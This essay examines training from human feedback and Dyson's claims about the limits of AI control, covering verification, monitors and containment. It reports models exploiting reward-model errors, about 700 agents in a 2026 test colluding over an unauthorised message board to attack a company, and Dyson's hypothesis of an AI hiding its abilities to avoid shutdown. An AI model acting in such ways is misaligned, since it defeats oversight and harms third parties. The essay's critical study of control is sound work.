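Language models also depend on people's choices, though clicks play only a small part. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people who chose each word. The District Court found that Google does not use clicks and queries at this stage for its Gemini models. Google had considered doing so but decided that the benefits weren't worth the cost. It does use some "Search data" later, to train the model that writes the AI summaries in its search results, but the evidence did not show what kind or how much.

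People rate a language model's answers after the model has learned from text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score each answer. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), so a one-point lead gives A a chance of about 73%. The researchers then adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores. People preferred the answers of an adjusted model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

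As with the cat, nobody can define a helpful answer exactly, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Relying on these preferences has the same weakness as click feedback, since a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as a website's owner can buy fake clicks.

### Learning without human examples

A machine can more easily do without people's judgments when the question can be stated exactly. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody had to judge its moves, because the rules determine who wins.

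AI companies now train language models on mathematics and programming in a similar way, using software to check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero (2025) this way, without showing it any human examples of how to reason through problems. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. People had still written the practice problems and the text the model first learned from.

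Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also did away with problems written by people. Their model sets itself programming puzzles, such as working out what a short program will print, and tries to solve them. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. To keep the puzzles at a useful level, the researchers reward the model for setting ones it solves only some of the time. A puzzle it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests.

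In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that some fresh human data still helps. They started from R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes questions and another copy answers each question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. This is a much weaker check than running a program. R-Zero's developers had found that the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Yu and colleagues gave the question writer a few human examples in each round and mixed human questions into the training. With these changes, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 3.0 points higher in mathematics than it did with R-Zero, and matched a system that had used about 20 times as much human data.

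The difference between the two studies probably comes from how answers were checked. A program's output shows whether an answer is right, while a model that learns from its own majority vote will also learn its own common mistakes. Neither study shows that a model can do without people, because both started with models that had already learned from human text. To judge whether a drawing looks like a cat, any automatic check has to get its standard from people, even if people don't have to judge every drawing.

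## What Dyson concludes about controlling AI

Dyson has made two independent arguments that people cannot fully control computers. In 2013 he argued from Turing's mathematics that no filter can keep out everything dangerous. In 2019 he argued that control is passing from programs to networks that nobody directs.

### Why no filter is perfect

Dyson (2013) wrote *NSA* in response to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He feared that the agency would move from tracking suspicious people to stamping out dangerous ideas, and he thought Turing had shown in 1936 why this could never fully work. No general method can tell in advance what every piece of code will do, so sometimes we can only run it and see. Dyson inferred that "no firewall that admits anything new can ever keep everything dangerous out". He argued similarly that a system with absolute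 power to protect itself against dangerous ideas will also shut out original ones.

The claim about firewalls doesn't follow. Predicting code is undecidable, the usual word for a yes-or-no question that is uncomputable, but that only means no single method works for all programs. Many individual programs are easy to predict. Here is one:

1. Start with any whole number.
2. If the number is 0, stop.
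3. Otherwise, subtract 1 and go back to step 2.

Starting from 10, the program stops after ten subtractions, and the same reasoning covers every other starting number. Now suppose the danger is a program that never stops, and a filter accepts only programs whose loops all count down this way. The filter will accept an unlimited number of programs that nobody has seen before, and none of them will run forever. But it will also reject many programs that would have stopped.

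Turing's result rules out a filter that admits every safe program and no dangerous one. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes this limit accurately. Dyson's remark about ideas also has the right form, since he says that complete protection must shut out some harmless things.

However, Turing's theorem is about programs, not ideas, and "dangerous" has no exact definition that a theorem could apply to. Surveillance also has a serious problem that doesn't depend on the theorem, which is that rough guesses about what people are thinking will produce many false alarms. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar raised this problem in *NSA and the problem of distinguishing good ideas from bad ones*, a sympathetic response to Dyson in Scientific American. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10 million are dangerous, and that a filter judges 99% of people correctly.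 It will flag 99 of the dangerous people, along with about 100,000 harmless ones.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the same mathematics to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. To contain it, they reasoned, we would need a checker that can tell whether any given program will harm people. They proved that no such checker can exist:

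1. Suppose that there is one.
2. Take any program and input. Write a new program that first runs the old one in isolation and then, if it finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if the old one stops. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program stops, which would solve the halting problem.

The paper accepts that some programs are predictable and that engineers can verify software for limited jobs such as scheduling trains. But it argues that a superintelligence would be too general to verify, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

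To show how hard prediction is, they pointed to Turing machines with only five states. Experts believed that about 40 of these machines run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. The general problem of predicting whether a machine will run forever is still unsolvable, but people can solve large parts of it.

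Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no checker works for every AI. They conclude that developers should build AI from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. In their simplest design, a second program checks each output before it leaves the system, and the system replaces any rejected output with a fixed, approved reply. This works even if nobody understands the model, as long as the model and the second program always finish running.

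A language model always finishes computing its next word, because this takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. But an agent, which calls the model repeatedly to carry out a task, might never finish. Melo and colleagues therefore want to limit the number of steps an agent can take. They acknowledge that stopping does not make a system safe, and that the main difficulty is writing a judge to recognise harmful outputs. To recognise every harmful output, the judge would need an exact definition of harm, which nobody has.

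Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee may lapse when a system rewrites itself. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether the system will remain safe after its next rewrite, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. That conclusion seems too strong, because a program that rewrites itself every day to print the next even number keeps changing, and we can still prove that it will never print an odd one.

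An AI could likewise refuse any change to itself that did not come with a proof of safety. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports a similar approach for single decisions. No fixed verifier can certify every safe decision once decisions become complicated enough, but each decision can come with its own easily checked proof. Such an AI would have to give up some harmless improvements because it could not prove them safe. It might still be very capable, though the theorems don't settle how capable.

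### What developers can prove today

In practice, developers can prove very little about large models. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove things about neural networks. A typical task is to prove that tiny changes to an image will not change the label a network gives it. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has more than a thousand times as many. One set of problems used two transformers, the type of network behind language models. Its designers had shrunk them to about 70,000 parameters each because transformers are hard to verify. Kaulen and colleagues call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

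Checking what an agent does is easier than proving things about the network inside it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors that can check an agent's behaviour against a formal rule in milliseconds. Translating people's wishes into such rules is still difficult, and so is checking large systems.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its plans, partly for political reasons. In early 2024 it hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, its programme director Ammann says that by May 2026 timely international agreement had become less likely. By then the agency had also moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools that help AI write software with proofs of correctness. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Ammann's predecessor David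 Dalrymple said his leading idea for demonstrating the tools was a formally verified firewall.

Such a firewall would be a good test of Dyson's claim. A proof could show that it lets through only the messages its rules allow, including messages nobody has sent before, but not that every permitted message is harmless, because a valid message may still persuade somebody to do something stupid.

### The map that directs the traffic

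Dyson also makes a second argument, which doesn't depend on undecidability. In *Childhood's End*, Dyson (2019) wrote that programmers once controlled machines by writing their instructions, but that machines now supply instructions to one another and to us. His best example is a live traffic map, which began as a record of traffic but now also affects it. Drivers see the map in exchange for reporting their speed and position. If it shows a delay on the main road, some of them take a side road. Data from their phones then show the side road slowing down and the main road clearing, so the next drivers get different advice.

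Dyson describes the result as a system with "no central model except the traffic itself" and says "no one is at the controls". He thinks search engines and social networks have changed in the same way. A search engine starts by recording what people find meaningful and ends up shaping it, much as click feedback lets today's rankings influence tomorrow's clicks.

This describes the feedback well, but it doesn't follow that nobody is in control. Nobody chooses the route of every car, but the company that runs the map decides what counts as a good route. If it stopped sending drivers past a school, thousands would change course the next morning. Dyson half admits this in the same essay when he says that "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. In his talk later that year, he said that an analog control system has no program in which "you can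 change a bit here and get a different outcome". The traffic map does have such a program, even if its owners can't foresee all the effects of changing it.

The map depends on its drivers' reports, but one driver who stops reporting makes almost no difference, and even a large boycott may do little to give drivers back control. Suppose that 200 drivers an hour report their speeds on a road, and that individual speeds typically differ from the average by 10 km/h. The map's estimate of the average will typically be off by 10/√200, or about 0.7 km/h. If three-quarters of the drivers leave, the error only doubles, to 1.4 km/h. Those who leave lose the map's help, and they still have to drive among people who follow it.

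A boycott would therefore have to include nearly everyone. It would also work slowly against a search engine or language model, which has already stored or learned from people's earlier choices. False reports can work faster. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. But disrupting the map gave the public no say in how it works. Laws and court orders, such as the one that requires Google to share search data, seem more promising.

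Recent events support Dyson's focus on networks better than traffic maps do. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, examined a security test that OpenAI ran in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Testing one agent on its own would not have revealed what the group would do.

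But the agents were ordinary digital programs, and the failure was one of isolation, a property that engineers can state exactly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists the isolation of sensitive processes among the properties that formal verification can ensure, though it accepts that verification cannot remove every risk. The incident shows that control over a network can fail badly, but it gives no reason to think that control must fail.

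### Ashby's law and the other two

Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, offers three laws of artificial intelligence:

1. An effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Dyson attributes this to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication.
2. A complex system is its own simplest description. Dyson attributes this to von Neumann.
3. Any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

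Ashby's own law, which he called the law of requisite variety, is more modest and concerns how many different responses a controller needs. Suppose an unheated room settles at one of eight whole-degree temperatures, from 11°C to 18°C, depending on the weather. Its heater has two settings, off and on, and adds 4 degrees when on. If we turn it on whenever the room would otherwise be below 15°C, the room always ends up at 15, 16, 17 or 18°C.

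However we use the heater, there will be at least four possible outcomes. With eight disturbances and two responses, at least one response must be used for four or more disturbances, and each of those leads to a different temperature. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes, provided that different disturbances met with the same response produce different outcomes. To hold the room at exactly 18°C, we would need eight settings.

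If any temperature from 15°C to 18°C will do, however, two settings are enough, so the heater doesn't have to be as complex as the weather. The variety a controller needs depends on its goal. Dyson's version of Ashby's law leaves this out, which makes control look harder than the law implies. Keeping an AI away from the internet takes far less variety than steering everything it might say. The controller's responses must also work, and the isolation in OpenAI's test failed.

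The second law has a similar limitation. Even if no complete description of a system is simpler than the system itself, a partial description may be simpler and still useful. For example, we can prove that a sorting program always puts names in alphabetical order without having to describe what it does to every possible list.

### A law that began in a story

The third law first appeared, in nearly the same words, in *Engineers' Dreams*, the 2008 story about Google. The main character, an elderly engineer called Ed, recalls a 1950s air-defence system whose million lines of code were close to the limit of what anyone could predict. Ed then thinks of Ashby's law, and the story follows it with what became the third law, calling it "the paradox of artificial intelligence". When Dyson presented it as a law eleven years later, he still gave no argument for it.

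New research on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, counts against the strongest reading of the third law. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if we count positive and negative activations separately. Many researchers had thought that single neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

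Parts of a system that behaves intelligently can therefore be simple enough to understand. Dyson could correctly reply that knowing what each neuron does is not the same as knowing what billions of connections will do together in a new situation, and nobody yet understands a whole language model in this second sense. But the law implies that nobody ever could, and the evidence is trending against that claim.

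Dyson points out that the law has a "loophole", because people can build something without understanding it. He was right about this. Developers train language models without being able to explain most of what the models have learned, so a lack of understanding does not protect us from powerful AI. He also says that no amount of supervision can close the loophole, that "provably 'good' AI is a myth", and that our relationship with true AI will always rest on faith.

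The loophole doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only that people can build AI without a proof of safety, not that they couldn't build it with one. A better reason for doubt is that "good" has no exact definition. A proof can show only that a system meets a written specification, and the specification may leave out something important. This fits Dyson's earlier point that people can recognise a drawing of a cat but cannot define one. In this sense he is probably right that nobody will prove an AI to be good. But engineers may prove that it cannot open a certain file or send a message without permission, and we would not have to take those things on faith.

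### An AI that hides

Dyson also uses the word "faith" for his belief that true AI may already exist. In his 2005 essay, he suggested that such an AI would not announce itself, because people might try to switch it off. Possible signs would be unexplained wealth, a thirst for information and storage, and efforts to secure its own power supply. The surest sign would be a circle of contented, well-fed people around it. He called this "a non-testable hypothesis, for now".

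By 2019 he had turned it into a test, telling the Edge meeting that a machine is truly intelligent if it is intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence. He compared this with a game-theory argument he had heard at a conference, that if there is a God, the payoff is higher if she does not reveal herself. The art historian Caroline Jones asked whether he was recommending faith in the kindness of AI. He said no, he was even more suspicious of AI than Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and meant only that a lack of proof that AI exists does not show that it is absent.

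That is correct, but it is no reason to believe a hidden AI exists. A pocket calculator also shows no sign of secret intelligence, so it passes Dyson's test as well as any machine could. If silence, wealth and contented people all count as evidence for a hidden AI, it is hard to think of anything that would count against one. The signs he listed in 2005 have ordinary explanations, since technology companies want money, data and electricity for their own reasons.

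Researchers can test a narrower claim, that an AI might sometimes conceal what it can do. They can give a model the same problems with and without a reason to do badly, and compare its scores. If they find no difference after many trials, the claim becomes less likely for that model.

### Open courts and no autonomous weapons

In 2013 Dyson proposed political remedies. He wanted to end the secrecy, but not to turn off the computers or stop collecting data. His model was Britain's security cameras, which are visible and which the police use under rules defined in open court. He thought people might accept a global store of internet data for law enforcement if an open court controlled access to it. He also wanted the United States to give up autonomous weapons and the use of code as a weapon, on its own if necessary. Nearly all countries had agreed to reject poison gas, even though it remained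 easy to obtain. He proposed an open and inexpensive system of civilian defence to replace the secret development of offensive weapons.

None of these remedies requires anyone to predict what code will do. A court can decide who may search a database without knowing what they will find. But the remedies do require somebody to be in charge of the systems, which is hard to reconcile with Dyson's later claim that nobody is. An agreement to give up weaponised code would also be harder to check than a ban on poison gas, because code is easy to copy and hide.

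Civilian defence looks more practical now than it did in 2013, partly because AI can help write verified software. ARIA intends to release its tools as open source. The firewall Dalrymple described would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.
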